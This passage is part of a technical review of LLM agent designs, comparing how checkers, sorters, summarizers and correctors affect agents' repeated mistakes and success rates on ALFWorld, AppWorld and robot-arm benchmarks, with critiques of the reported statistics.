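*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) repeated the measurement with eight small models playing Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Connect Four and Othello. On average, the record of a failure again made the failed move more likely, and the copying term again accounted for nearly all of the increase. But the effect was less uniform. Four models clearly showed it, three gave unclear results, and Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat the move. The average effect was clear for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game.

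The results make more sense after sorting the moves by how likely the model was to play them in the first place.

| Probability of the move before the attempt | Greedy choice before the failure | Greedy choice after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% |

Writing a move into the history pulls its probability toward a middling level, almost regardless of where it began, so an unlikely move becomes more likely. For moves that were already likely, the record of the failure helps, because without it the model would choose the same move 91% of the time. But it doesn't help enough, and the model still repeats more than a third of these moves.

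The second row is more relevant to a real agent, because a real agent makes the mistakes that its own weights favor. The tool experiment therefore probably overstates how often the history causes a repeat that would not otherwise have happened. When two small models played whole games, 72% of their failed moves were exact repeats with the ordinary history, compared with 94% when the program deleted each failure. When the program blocked repeats, the models mostly made different illegal moves.

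The tendency to copy seems to arise early in training. Gumaan followed OLMo 2 1B through its published training stages and found the effect before any training to follow instructions. Most of it disappeared at the stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. All the models in both studies have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and in the tool experiment the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. We don't yet know whether the strongest current models copy failed commands in this way, but their perfect ALFWorld scores suggest that any such effect rarely makes them fail there.

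### Facts that drop out of view

Shortening an agent's history removes old observations along with old mistakes. In eight environments, including ALFWorld, Wan and colleagues compared agents given their full history with agents given only the last six rounds.

| Model | ALFWorld, full history | ALFWorld, last six rounds | Average of eight, full history | Average of eight, last six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
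| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 61.0 | 68.2 | 54.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 21.5 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0 | 52.5 | 64.6 | 66.0 |

On average, all three models did better with less history. But GPT-4o-mini lost almost ten points in ALFWorld, where an agent that sees only the last six rounds has no record of the drawers it searched earlier. It will search some of them again, which looks the same as a loop caused by copying. Qwen3-8B gained seven points from the same cut, so for that model the harm from the old replies must have outweighed the value of the facts in them.

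A model can also fail to use a fact that is still in the text, as it did with the location of the second pillow in the two-pillow episode. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured such lapses with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record with a short code and two numbers. It had to number the record, add the two numbers, and report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. In the second half of the task, it missed 4% of duplicates when the code had first appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, but 25% when the code had first appeared 150 steps earlier. It also began to report new codes as duplicates, which it had almost never done in the first half.

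The same task helps to separate the effect of a context's length from the effect of its content. The record number only has to go up by one each time, and the model never got it wrong in 8,000 steps. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each new record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, while the sums stayed about as accurate as before. Total length can't explain these errors. The block made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, and prompts without the block grew far longer than that by step 400 while the numbering stayed correct.

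Once the count was wrong, it tended to stay wrong. When Serval changed one of the model's own answers to make the count 10 too high, the model continued from the false value in all 20 runs. When a line stating the true count came before each new message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps, also in all 20 runs.

A further experiment kept the irrelevant block in place and added either this reminder or a neutral text of the same length. The numbering failed in 0 of 20 runs with the reminder and 19 of 20 with the neutral text, so the extra length alone did not help. The reminder may have worked partly because it sounded like an instruction. It also came from a program that always supplied the right number, whereas a model that summarizes its own history could get the number wrong.

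It is hard to tell here whether the false entry in the history or the missing fact caused the error, because the reminder fixes both. The model carried the planted number forward, and the reminder supplied the fact that would have corrected it. In practice the two problems may often occur together, since an agent that has lost track of the original observation has only its own mistaken note to rely on.

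### A puzzle that was easier with false observations

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) describes a case where more accurate observations did not help an agent, which is evidence that agents don't fail mainly because they lack facts. The agent had to solve the Lockbox, a board with four movable parts, each of which may block others in ways the agent has to discover. In a simulation, GPT-4o received a text description of the parts after each move. With a chosen probability, the program reported the opposite of what had happened to the part the agent had tried to move.

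GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials when the reports were accurate and in about two thirds when 40% of them were false. With still more false reports, its success rate fell. It repeated a sequence of three or more actions in about 80% of trials with accurate reports. That share fell by roughly a quarter, to its lowest level, when 40% of the reports were false, and rose again when more were false.

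Zenkri and Brock suggest that false reports break up loops. When a part won't move, an accurate report describes the same state as before, so the model is likely to repeat the same action, while a false report changes the text it reads. This fits Gumaan's result that an agent repeats a failure right away once the record of it is deleted. Whether the report is accurate or the record is deleted, the model gets nearly the same text as before.

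The experiment shows that the false reports raised the success rate in this puzzle, but it shows only a correlation between success and fewer loops. A trial that succeeds early has fewer actions, and so fewer chances to repeat a sequence, which would reduce the number of loops even if loops did no harm. There were only 30 trials at each noise level, and GPT-4o is an old model. This evidence is too weak to justify adding false observations to an agent. Still, it suggests that a checker could improve an agent's results just by giving the actor new text, even if that text is wrong.

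### Testing the pot-and-pan mistake

Four changes to the context can help show why an agent keeps mistaking a pot for a pan. An experimenter should test each change separately, starting from a saved copy of the episode, and examine both the agent's first attempt to take the pan and its decision right after that attempt fails.

| Change | If the mistake goes away | If the mistake stays |
|---|---|---|
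| Ask in a clean context, with only the task and the current observation | Something in the history caused it | The weights favor it, given this task text |
| Sample many answers from the same context | It was a matter of chance | The context and weights together favor it |
| Remove the failed command from the history | The agent was copying | The agent arrives at the command again by itself |
| Restate the missing fact just before the decision | The fact was missing or unused | The model has the fact and still draws the wrong conclusion |

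The clean-context test needs two versions. One asks for the next action, as the actor's prompt did, and the other asks directly whether the observation lists a pan. A model might answer the direct question correctly and still write the wrong action, because the question points to the right detail. The better result would then come from the new question as much as from removing the history. One version should also leave out the example episodes at the top of the ReAct prompt. They show agents finding an object and then taking it, so the thought "I have found the pan" could be copied from an example.

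Resampling about twenty times gives a rough idea of how strongly the model favors the mistake. With two possible answers and independent samples, a majority vote among 11 samples is wrong about 8% of the time if the wrong answer has a probability of 30%. If the wrong answer has a probability of 70%, the vote is wrong about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a single answer. Separating the effect of the weights from that of the history requires comparing these samples with samples from the clean context, because the weights and the history are the same in every sample drawn from the full history.

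Removing the failed command from the history can test whether the agent is copying it, but only at the second decision, because at the first there is no failed command to copy. Deleting the command also removes the evidence that it failed, so the agent may try it again. A better version replaces the command with a neutral note that one attempt at this burner failed. If the agent repeats the command after a plain deletion but not after the note, it needed to know about the failure and was not copying. If it repeats the command only when the exact words are in the history, copying is the likely cause. The test should be run with and without the thought about having found the pan, since that thought may contribute more to the error than the command does.

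The reminder should say only that there is a pot on the first burner, in the game's own words. Adding that a pot isn't a pan would give away the answer and could correct the mistake whatever its cause. A neutral text of the same length serves as a control, as in Serval's experiment.

In Chen and Chang's excerpt, the word "pot" appeared only one step earlier, so it was hardly too far back for the agent to use. The excerpt also contains no earlier mistake of this kind for the agent to copy. The first error therefore more likely came from a wrong association in the weights or a pattern in the example episodes. If the agent tried the same command again twenty steps later, all three causes would be possible.

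## A checker and a sorter added to a household agent

InterAct, which Chen and Chang built in 2023, is meant to stop an agent from misreading an object before the mistake puts a failed command in its history. It adds a checker that looks for the target at each place and a sorter that ranks the places to search to a ReAct agent, and it rewrites the prompt for tasks with two objects. The ReAct agent runs on text-davinci-002, and the checker and sorter run on ChatGPT.

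### How the helpers take part in an episode

The actor learns to work with the helpers from example episodes at the top of its prompt. Chen and Chang print these episodes in an appendix. One is set in a kitchen with 30 receptacles, where the task is to heat an egg and put it on the dining table.

1. The actor writes that it first needs to find an egg, and puts the word "egg" in double square brackets. The brackets mark the target for the helpers.
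2. The actor issues the command "sorting(egg)". The reply is a list of all 30 receptacles, with the likeliest places first: the fridge, the three countertops, then the dining table.
3. The actor repeats this order in a thought and goes to the fridge. The game replies that the fridge is closed, and the actor receives this reply unchanged.
4. The actor opens the fridge. The game would now list the contents, but there is no egg among them, so the actor reads only "egg is not here".
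5. The first two countertops bring the same reply. The third has an egg on it, so the actor receives the game's full list, which also includes a bowl, a butter knife and a kettle.
6. The actor takes the egg, heats it in the microwave and puts it on the table. During these steps it reads the game's own replies.

If the target were a pan and a burner held only a pot, the actor would read "pan is not here" and never see the word "pot". The checker therefore filters what the actor reads, but doesn't judge the actor's thoughts or commands. As Chen and Chang describe it, the checker needs only the target's name and the newest observation, so it could run as an isolated call.

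Filtering slows the growth of the actor's history and leaves fewer distractions in it, because "Egg is not here" is much shorter than a list of a dozen objects. But the actor also loses facts it may need later. In an Examine in Light task, the actor has to find both an object and a lamp. If the checker works the same way there, an actor looking for a bowl on a desk that holds only the lamp will read "bowl is not here" and may have to search for the lamp again.

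### The search for a second object

The third change concerns Pick Two & Place. In the new example, the agent has to put two credit cards in a dresser, and it finds the first on the dining table. After delivering it, the agent writes that it should go back to the dining table to look for another and, if there isn't one, continue with the side table, the armchairs, the bed and the other places on its list. It leaves out the countertop, which it has already searched, and it doesn't call the sorter again.

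The example in the prompt addresses the failure in the two-pillow episode, where the agent crossed the armchair off its list although the second pillow was still there. Chen and Chang write that the model plans the second search by itself, but the example shows it exactly where to go first. The prompt thus includes task-specific advice that a place with one credit card may have more. The example doesn't involve a helper, so a plain ReAct agent could use it too.

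### The argument for a separate checker

Chen and Chang don't explain why another model call should fix the actor's mistakes, but their argument depends on the same four premises as most arguments for a role split.

1. The error is a local judgment, which a call can make from a small piece of text.
2. A separate call makes this judgment correctly.
3. The verdict changes the actor's next action.
4. The checker rarely rejects something that is right.

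The pot-and-pan mistake satisfies the first premise, because the target's name and one observation are enough to show the mistake. The two-pillow failure doesn't, because the agent has to remember what it left on the armchair. For the second premise, Chen and Chang write that ChatGPT told similar objects apart, but they give no accuracy figure.

InterAct's design nearly guarantees the third premise. The verdict replaces the observation, so the actor can't overlook it as it could overlook advice. But this also makes the fourth premise more important, because the two kinds of checker error have very different consequences. After a false acceptance, the actor receives the full list and is no worse off than a ReAct agent. A false alarm hides an egg that is really there, and if it is the only egg in the kitchen, the actor will search all the other receptacles and probably fail.

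### What the four runs found

Chen and Chang ran the agent without helpers, with each helper alone, and with all three changes. The table gives success rates in percent, with the number of tasks of each type in brackets.

| System | Pick (24) | Clean (31) | Heat (23) | Cool (21) | Examine (18) | Pick Two (17) | All (134) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 88 | 55 | 90 | 81 | 75 | 53 | 73 | 65–80 |
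| ReAct + checker | 85 | 81 | 100 | 87 | 92 | 75 | 86 | 80–91 |
| ReAct + sorter | 84 | 76 | 88 | 73 | 80 | 67 | 78 | 71–84 |
| InterAct | 100 | 96 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 95–100 |

The intervals are calculated as if the 134 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks. The checker's gain over plain ReAct is 13 points, give or take about 10, so it is probably real. The sorter's gain of 5 points has a similar margin of error and could easily be due to chance. The 8-point difference between the checker and the sorter is also within the margin of error. InterAct's lead over the other three runs is too large to be due to chance. Since all four systems attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but the published results are only percentages.

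On some task types, the agent did worse with just the checker or just the sorter than with neither. Its Pick & Place score fell slightly with either one, and the sorter also lowered its heating score by 2 points and its cooling score by 8. Each drop amounts to two tasks at most, so these results aren't evidence of harm.

The single-helper results look odd next to the last row, where the full system, InterAct, solved every Pick & Place task. If the two helpers' effects added up, the overall score would be about 91%, but InterAct reached 98%. Most of the extra tasks it solved are in Pick & Place and cooling, where a plan for finding a second object doesn't help. The helpers may work better together, the runs may be noisy, or the full system may have differed from the single-helper runs in some other way.

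Several entries can't come from a single run through the tasks. With 18 tasks, one run can score 72% or 78% but not 75%, and with 21 tasks it can score 95% but not 94%. Such entries may be averages over several runs, or mistakes. Chen and Chang say the 98% comes from their "top-performing" trial, in which the agent failed 2 of the 134 tasks, but they don't report how many trials they ran. If they chose the best of several, 98% somewhat overstates typical performance.

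The results also put a number on something that they did not measure, the share of failures that begin with a misidentified object. Let $p_0$ be the success rate without the checker and $m$ the share of failures that begin this way. Let $d$ be the probability that the checker prevents the mistake, $r$ the probability that the actor then finishes the task, and $\phi$ the share of otherwise successful episodes that a false alarm ruins. The checker then changes the success rate by

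$$\Delta = (1 - p_0)\,m\,d\,r - p_0\,\phi.$$

With $p_0 = 0.73$ and $\Delta = 0.13$, the product $m\,d\,r$ must be at least $0.13/0.27$, or 0.48. If the checker's only benefit was preventing failures caused by misidentified objects, those failures must make up about half of ReAct's total or more. Anyone with the transcripts of the failed runs could count them. A much lower share would mean that the checker run also gained from something else, such as the shorter history.

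The fourth premise seems to hold in this benchmark. InterAct failed only two tasks, so false alarms caused at most two failures in that run.

### Mistakes in the baseline rows

The published table also has rows for older methods, and some of them don't match their sources. BUTLER is an agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained on demonstrations of the tasks. Chen and Chang correctly give its success rate as 37% in the text, but their table gives 57%. All seven numbers in their BUTLER row match the row for ReAct's average over six prompts in the table by Yao and colleagues.

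The row for BUTLER with greedy decoding has 6% for cleaning tasks and 46% overall, where the original has 26% and 22%. Several entries in the row for an agent that acts without thoughts are off by a point or two. These are probably copying mistakes and don't affect the four runs above, but they suggest that nobody checked the table very carefully.

The ReAct baseline is 73% in the table and 75% in the introduction and conclusion, but scores differ more between teams. Yao and colleagues reported 78% for a plain ReAct agent on the same model, text-davinci-002. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported 62%. This 16-point spread is larger than the checker's gain. Against the 78%, the checker would add 8 points and the sorter nothing. The 73% is still the fairer comparison because one team ran it alongside the other systems, but the spread shows how much scores can depend on details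 of the set-up.

### A second model or a second role

InterAct differs from the ReAct baseline in its models as well as its roles. Chen and Chang say they chose ChatGPT as the sorter because text-davinci-002 may lack the factual knowledge and common sense to rank places well. They print a ranking from each model and judge ChatGPT's more sensible. They also describe the confusion of pots with pans as a weakness of text-davinci-002 that ChatGPT doesn't share. These are reasons to use a better model for these questions, even if the role prompts have no effect.

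Four more runs would have helped to separate the possible causes:

- text-davinci-002 as its own checker and sorter, which would keep the roles and remove the second model
- ChatGPT as the actor, with no helpers
- both helpers, with the old prompt for two-object tasks
- the new example episodes, with no helpers

The first of these is a same-weights test, which other teams have since run on other systems. Nobody can now run it on the original actor, text-davinci-002, because OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) also reports difficulty reproducing the published results of ReAct, the plain baseline, and tests open models instead.

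Other teams tried ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, as a ReAct actor, and it did badly. Sun and colleagues measured 48% for it and 62% for text-davinci-002. Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2023), in *Dynamic Planning with a LLM*, measured 54% for gpt-3.5-turbo. They explain that it is more conversational than text-davinci-002, so it is less likely to write a command in the exact form the game accepts.

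So replacing the actor with ChatGPT would probably have lowered the score. One model can be better than another at recognizing a pan but worse at typing the command "take pan 1 from stoveburner 1". InterAct may have succeeded by giving each model the part of the job it did better. That is a sensible way to combine two flawed models, but it doesn't show that a single model improves when it plays two roles.

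### How much the new examples could explain

The plan for finding a second object applies only to the 17 Pick Two & Place tasks. The baseline failed about eight of them, and fixing all eight would raise the overall score by only 6 points. Most of the 25-point gain must therefore come from other changes.

But the heating example is also new. It contains the brackets, the call to the sorter, and a search that finds nothing three times before it succeeds. Small changes to examples can have large effects on these agents. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) rewrote ReAct's ALFWorld examples in several ways without adding helpers.

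| Change to the example episodes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Two failed commands added | 43.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Two failed commands added, with explanations | 41.6% | 36.6% | 30.0% |

Moving the thoughts to the start raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 19 points, more than InterAct's checker added, but lowered Claude Opus's score. Because the effect differed between models, nobody could have predicted how text-davinci-002 would respond to Chen and Chang's new examples, so the run with those examples and no helpers matters.

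### Whether a name match could do the checker's job

Shridhar and colleagues generated the game's goals and observations from templates that use the same object names. If a goal is to "put a pan in" some receptacle, the observations also call that object a pan. A program can therefore check whether the pan is on a burner just by looking for the word "pan" in the list of objects there.

AdaPlanner, by Sun and colleagues, appeared three months before InterAct and already had such a check. Its language model writes a plan as a short Python program. In the example plans, the program first calls a language model to sort the receptacles by how likely they are to contain the target. It then visits them in that order, opens any that are closed, and stops when the target's name appears in the observation. The sorting step does the same job as InterAct's sorter, and a line of code replaces the checker.

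With text-davinci-002 as its language model, AdaPlanner solved 92% of the tasks. Nine of its 11 failures were in Pick Two & Place. On the other five task types, it failed 2 of 117 tasks, the same number as InterAct. InterAct's whole advantage was therefore in the one task type for which it had a special search plan, and a language-model checker doesn't seem to have been necessary for the other five.

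AdaPlanner has other strengths that could explain part of its score. It tests whether each subgoal has succeeded and revises the plan if not. It also writes plans as code, and when Sun and colleagues replaced the code with ordinary language, the score with gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 81% to 46%. That change probably removed the name match too, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

If the program matches names by searching for a string of letters, it will find "pot" in "potato" and "knife" in "butterknife". One of AdaPlanner's examples searches for "pen", which also occurs in "You open the drawer". Matching whole object names avoids this. The program also needs an exception for closed receptacles, so that it doesn't reply "egg is not here" to an agent in front of a closed fridge that may contain the egg.

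A recent experiment supports the same conclusion, although its checker has a different job. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), agents planned up to five actions at once and predicted the result of each. A checker compared each prediction with the game's reply, and if they didn't match, the agent made a new plan. The checker was a language model in one version and, in the other, a small program that turns both texts into vectors and measures how similar they are. Both checkers judged all 300 hand-labeled pairs from ALFWorld correctly, and the agents' success rates were the same with either one. The version with the language model used 6% more tokens.

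Language-model checkers become more useful when the wording of goals varies. Shridhar and colleagues also collected goals that people had written in their own words, which contain 189 nouns, such as "skillet", that the templates never use. If a goal asked for a skillet, a name match would reject every pan in the kitchen, but a language model would probably treat a skillet as a kind of pan. In an environment that returns images, Zhu and colleagues used a vision-language model as the checker. About 89% of the results it accepted matched the prediction, and it accepted 87% of the true matches.

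### What a better search order adds

The sorter can shorten a search, but this turns a failure into a success only if the agent would otherwise have run out of steps or lost its way. Dagan and colleagues compared a good search order with a random one in their system, LLM-DP, which keeps track of objects reliably. LLM-DP stores what it has observed in a structured record, and a conventional planning program works out the actions. The model gpt-3.5-turbo translates the goal into the planner's language and guesses where unseen objects might be.

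LLM-DP solved 96% of the tasks whether it used the model's guesses or random ones. The model's guesses shortened the average successful episode from 15.0 actions to 13.2 but raised total tokens from 67,000 to 633,000. A sorter might help a ReAct agent more, because a ReAct agent can lose track of where it has been. Still, a sensible ranking alone doesn't seem to decide whether an agent succeeds in ALFWorld.

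The results for systems built on these two models are easier to compare side by side.

| Model | How the system identifies objects | Other additions | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | The actor reads the list | None | 48%, 54% | Sun and colleagues; Dagan and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | The actor reads the list | None | 62%, 73%, 78% | Sun and colleagues; Chen and Chang; Yao and colleagues |
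| text-davinci-002 | ChatGPT as checker | None | 86% | Chen and Chang |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Name match | Sorting, plans in code, plan revision | 81% | Sun and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | Name match | Sorting, plans in code, plan revision | 92% | Sun and colleagues |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Structured record | Planning program | 96% | Dagan and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | ChatGPT as checker | ChatGPT as sorter, new search plan | 98% | Chen and Chang |

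Every system that moved object recognition out of the actor, whether to a separate language-model call or to ordinary code, did better than a plain ReAct agent on the same model. The systems differ in too many ways to rank the methods. LLM-DP, for example, needs someone to first write a formal description of what every action does. But the pattern suggests that identifying objects outside the actor's call helped, and that the method of identifying them mattered less.

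Newer models have largely closed this gap without any helpers. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 89% for plain ReAct-style agents on three recent models, one of which has only 4 billion parameters. This is slightly higher than text-davinci-002 reached with ChatGPT as its checker.

### A supervisor for the errors that remained

InterAct did not eliminate repetition. Chen and Chang found that the agent depended heavily on its examples in the failed episodes. If the examples left out a situation, the actor failed to detect even trivial mistakes and repeated the same actions. The checker could not help because it only looks for the target object.

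They therefore tried another ChatGPT call as a supervisor to spot such errors. They warn that its judgment was unreliable and that it could misidentify an error and so lead the agent into wrong actions. They found GPT-4 much better than ChatGPT at detecting errors, but they give no figures for either model and write that larger tests with GPT-4 would have needed funding.

The supervisor's job is much harder than the checker's, which is to answer a yes-or-no question about one line of text. The supervisor has to read the episode so far, work out what the agent should have done, and decide whether a second visit to a drawer is sensible or pointless. That isn't a local judgment, so the first premise no longer holds, and the supervisor's misjudgments make the second and fourth doubtful too. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had the same role here, so the improvement in error detection came from the stronger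 model, which is also a hint about the cause of InterAct's gains.

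## Gains reported when one model plays several roles

InterAct ran its helpers on a different model from its actor, so the second model may have produced much of InterAct's gain. Other teams have used one model for every role, which rules out that explanation for their own gains. Splitting one model into roles can change four things, and each has its own control experiment.

| What the role split changes | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
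|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Check this code" | The same text and number of calls, with a neutral instruction |
| The text in view | A checker that doesn't see the history | The same checker with the full history |
| Outside information | A page of documentation | A single agent with the same page |
| The number of calls | Three calls per step, or one more attempt | A single agent with as many calls or attempts |

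Most published systems change several of these at once and compare the result with a plain agent. A gain shows that the combination works, but identifying what caused it requires other evidence.

### One small model as summarizer, actor and corrector

In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) used the small open model Qwen3-8B for all three roles of an agent in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The agent operates the apps by writing Python code that can call any of 457 API endpoints. The team ran everything on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which could hold either the model's 16-bit weights with a context of 12,000 tokens or weights compressed to 4 bits with a context of about 32,000 tokens.

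The team began by studying how the plain agent failed. It often called an endpoint without reading the documentation first, although its prompt told it to. After an error, it guessed at the parameters instead of looking them up. The failed guesses filled the context until the agent lost track of the access tokens it had already obtained, so it fetched them again. The team designed the three roles to interrupt this sequence.

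1. The summarizer shortens the history once it passes 24,000 characters or 6,000 tokens. It leaves the first 26 and last 6 messages as they are and summarizes the middle, copying access tokens and API outputs exactly.
2. The actor reads the shortened history and the newest observation, and proposes a block of code.
3. The corrector reads the proposed code, the documentation for the endpoints in it, and the latest execution result if the previous step failed. It does not receive the history. It classifies the error, cites evidence for its diagnosis, and writes a corrected block, which the program runs in place of the actor's.

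In symbols, the summarizer turns the history $h_t$ into $\tilde h_t = \pi_\theta^{\text{sum}}(h_t)$. With $a_t$ for the actor's code, $a'_t$ for the corrected code and $d_t$ for the documentation, the whole system follows the policy

$$\pi^{\text{scaf}}(a'_t \mid h_t) = \sum_{a_t} \pi_\theta^{\text{correct}}(a'_t \mid a_t, d_t)\; \pi_\theta^{\text{agent}}(a_t \mid \tilde h_t, o_t).$$

All three calls use the same weights $\theta$. The formula leaves out the latest execution result, but it shows that isolation lets the rest of the history influence the corrector only through the actor's code.

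The test set has 168 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each agent attempted each task once, with greedy decoding. McClendon and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Tasks | 16-bit, plain | 16-bit, three roles | 4-bit, plain | 4-bit, corrector only | 4-bit, three roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (57) | 9 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Medium (48) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
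| Hard (63) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All (168) | 9 (5.4%) | 15 (8.9%) | 5 (3.0%) | 8 (4.8%) | 10 (5.9%) |
| 95% interval | 2.8–9.9% | 5.5–14.2% | 1.3–6.8% | not given | 3.3–10.6% |

The success rate rose by about two thirds in one setting and doubled in the other, but these gains amount to six and five more tasks, respectively. The intervals overlap widely. If the two 16-bit runs were independent samples, the gain would be 3.6 points, give or take 5.5.

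Because both agents attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive. At best, the 16-bit agent with three roles solved every task the plain agent solved, plus six more. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 3% of the time, or 7% if the agent gained seven tasks and lost one. The 4-bit agent with three roles must have failed the one hard task that the plain agent solved, so at best it gained six tasks and lost one, which chance would produce about 13% of the time. The effect may well be real, since the three-role agent did better in both settings, but this is weak evidence for it.

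Raising the model's precision from 4-bit to 16-bit helped about as much as adding the roles. The 16-bit agent without roles solved nine tasks, compared with ten for the 4-bit agent with all three roles.

### What the corrector contributed

In the 4-bit setting, the corrector alone accounts for three of the five extra tasks. McClendon and colleagues credit much of its value to isolation, because a call without the history can't carry over the actor's mistaken reasoning or continue its loops. But the corrector also added documentation, a new instruction and a second call. GPT-4o assigned a main cause to each failure, and their counts of these causes fit documentation better than isolation as the explanation.

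| Main cause of failure, 4-bit | Plain agent | Three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or mishandled credentials | 46 | 43 |
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 |
| Wrong API parameters | 29 | 15 |
| Missing call or wrong API name | 13 | 17 |
| Repetition or loop | 3 | 2 |
| Context too long | 1 | 0 |
| Everything else | 28 | 27 |
| All failures | 163 | 158 |

Wrong parameters caused 14 fewer failures, as expected when a call reads the page that lists the correct parameters. But only five more tasks succeeded, and reasoning failures rose by 11, so many agents probably got past the parameter error and then failed at something else.

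Loops fell from three cases to two, which is no evidence that isolation stops them. Some loops may also have been missed, since an agent that keeps fetching the same lost token would probably be labeled a credential failure. Testing the effect of isolation would require a corrector that also receives the history, and testing the effect of documentation would require a plain agent whose program inserts the relevant page automatically.

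The paper is inconsistent about which setting and tasks these failures came from. The plain agent's failure counts also appear in a table labeled as the 16-bit setting, but they total 163, which matches only the 4-bit agent. The 16-bit agent failed 159 tasks. According to the text, the failure analysis used AppWorld's training tasks, but the tables are labeled with the test tasks. If the team designed the roles around failures on the test tasks, the scores somewhat overstate how well the system would do on new tasks.

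Isolation also created a problem on hard tasks, which need access tokens and user IDs from much earlier steps. The corrector had never seen these values and sometimes invented placeholders. The fall to zero on the hard tasks is a difference of one task and could be chance, but code with an invented token can't work. The team suggests giving the corrector a short list of verified values, which would supply the facts it needs without the actor's reasoning.

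The plain agent may have been a weak baseline. McClendon and colleagues cite another team whose Qwen3-8B agent, without any added memory, solved 33% of AppWorld tasks at least once in four attempts and averaged 15% per attempt. They attribute the gap between these results and their own plain agent's 5.4% to the repeated attempts. That explains the 33% but not the 15%, which is an average over single attempts and so measures the same thing as the 5.4%. Something else in the set-up, such as the prompt, the context length or the sampling, probably made more difference than the three roles did.

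### Household agents that received extra facts

Two older studies added roles to agents in ALFWorld, and the new roles in both studies brought new facts. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) described a software library for connecting several agents. Its first ALFWorld system had an assistant, which ran on gpt-3.5-turbo and chose the actions, and an executor, which carried out the valid command closest in wording to each chosen action. This system solved an average of 54% of the 134 test tasks over three attempts. With a third role, the grounding agent, the average rose to 69%.

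The grounding agent supplies facts such as "You must find and take the object before you can examine it" at the start of the task and whenever the assistant issues the same action three times in a row. The researchers compiled these facts themselves by reading failed attempts and working out what the assistant didn't know. A short program could do the grounding agent's job by counting identical actions and inserting fixed text, so the gain doesn't depend on a second language-model role.

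The results by task type suggest that the facts mattered. Wu and colleagues found that the assistant often acted as if it had taken an object when it had only found it, which caused most of its failures in two task types. Success rates in these types rose from 50% to 78% for Examine in Light and from 61% to 79% for Pick & Place, while cleaning tasks rose only from 58% to 64%. Putting the same facts in the assistant's prompt would show whether the timing of the reminder also helped.

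The same paper has a comparison closer to a pure role split. In a system that answers questions about supply chains by writing code, one model call writes the code and another, the safeguard, checks whether it is safe. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, the team compared this arrangement with a single agent that did both jobs. The separate safeguard raised the F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) for spotting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The safeguard has a narrower instruction and its own message history, and either could explain the gain.

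In *OPEx*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024) split their ALFWorld agent into a reasoner, which describes a plan, and an actor, which turns the plan into commands. Both also received rules about the environment, for example that the agent can't carry more than one object. A language model or a person wrote these rules after looking at records of exploration.

| Agent | Success in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
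| ReAct | 66% |
| OPEx | 73% |
| OPEx with rules learned from exploration | 78% |
| OPEx with rules from people | 84% |

Shi and colleagues take the rising scores as support for the dialogue between roles, but the last three rows differ in the rules. The role split explains at most the rise from 66% to 73%, which is about nine tasks and within the margin of error. It may not explain even that, because they introduce the dialogue and the rules together and don't make clear whether the 73% agent used the dialogue.

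In ALFRED, the visual benchmark that ALFWorld mirrors, removing only the planner lowered success from 35.9% to 30.6%. Removing only the observer, a call that condenses what the agent sees into a short description, raised success from 35.9% to 37.8%. Giving the agent perfect information about the objects in view and their distances helped far more than either role, raising success to 59.4%.

Since the best current models solve every ALFWorld task without helpers, a new role could hardly show a gain there today.

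### A planner, a coder and a supervisor for a robot arm

*MALMM* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of role splitting because the single agent received the same information as the multi-role system. The study used GPT-4-turbo to control a simulated robot arm. The single agent plans the next step, writes Python code to move the arm, and then reads the new positions of all the objects. The MALMM system divides this work among a planner, a coder and a supervisor that decides which of them goes next. The team wrote equivalent prompts for both systems, splitting the single agent's instructions among the three roles.

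Each system attempted nine tasks 25 times each, with objects in different positions. MALMM succeeded in 81% of attempts and did better than the single agent on every task. The paper gives the single agent's average as 50%, although the agent's nine task scores average 48%. On a real robot arm, MALMM succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts and the single agent in 13. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

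For two of the tasks, stacking blocks and emptying a container, the team added the components one at a time.

| System | Stack blocks | Empty container | Both, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no feedback between steps | 8% | 12% | 5 |
| Single agent with feedback | 20% | 36% | 14 |
| Planner and coder | 36% | 48% | 21 |
| Planner, coder and supervisor | 56% | 64% | 30 |

The first addition, outside information about where the objects are after each step, brought nine more successes without any role split. Separating the planner from the coder brought seven more, which could be due to chance, and adding the supervisor brought another nine. Together, the role changes more than doubled the single agent's successes.

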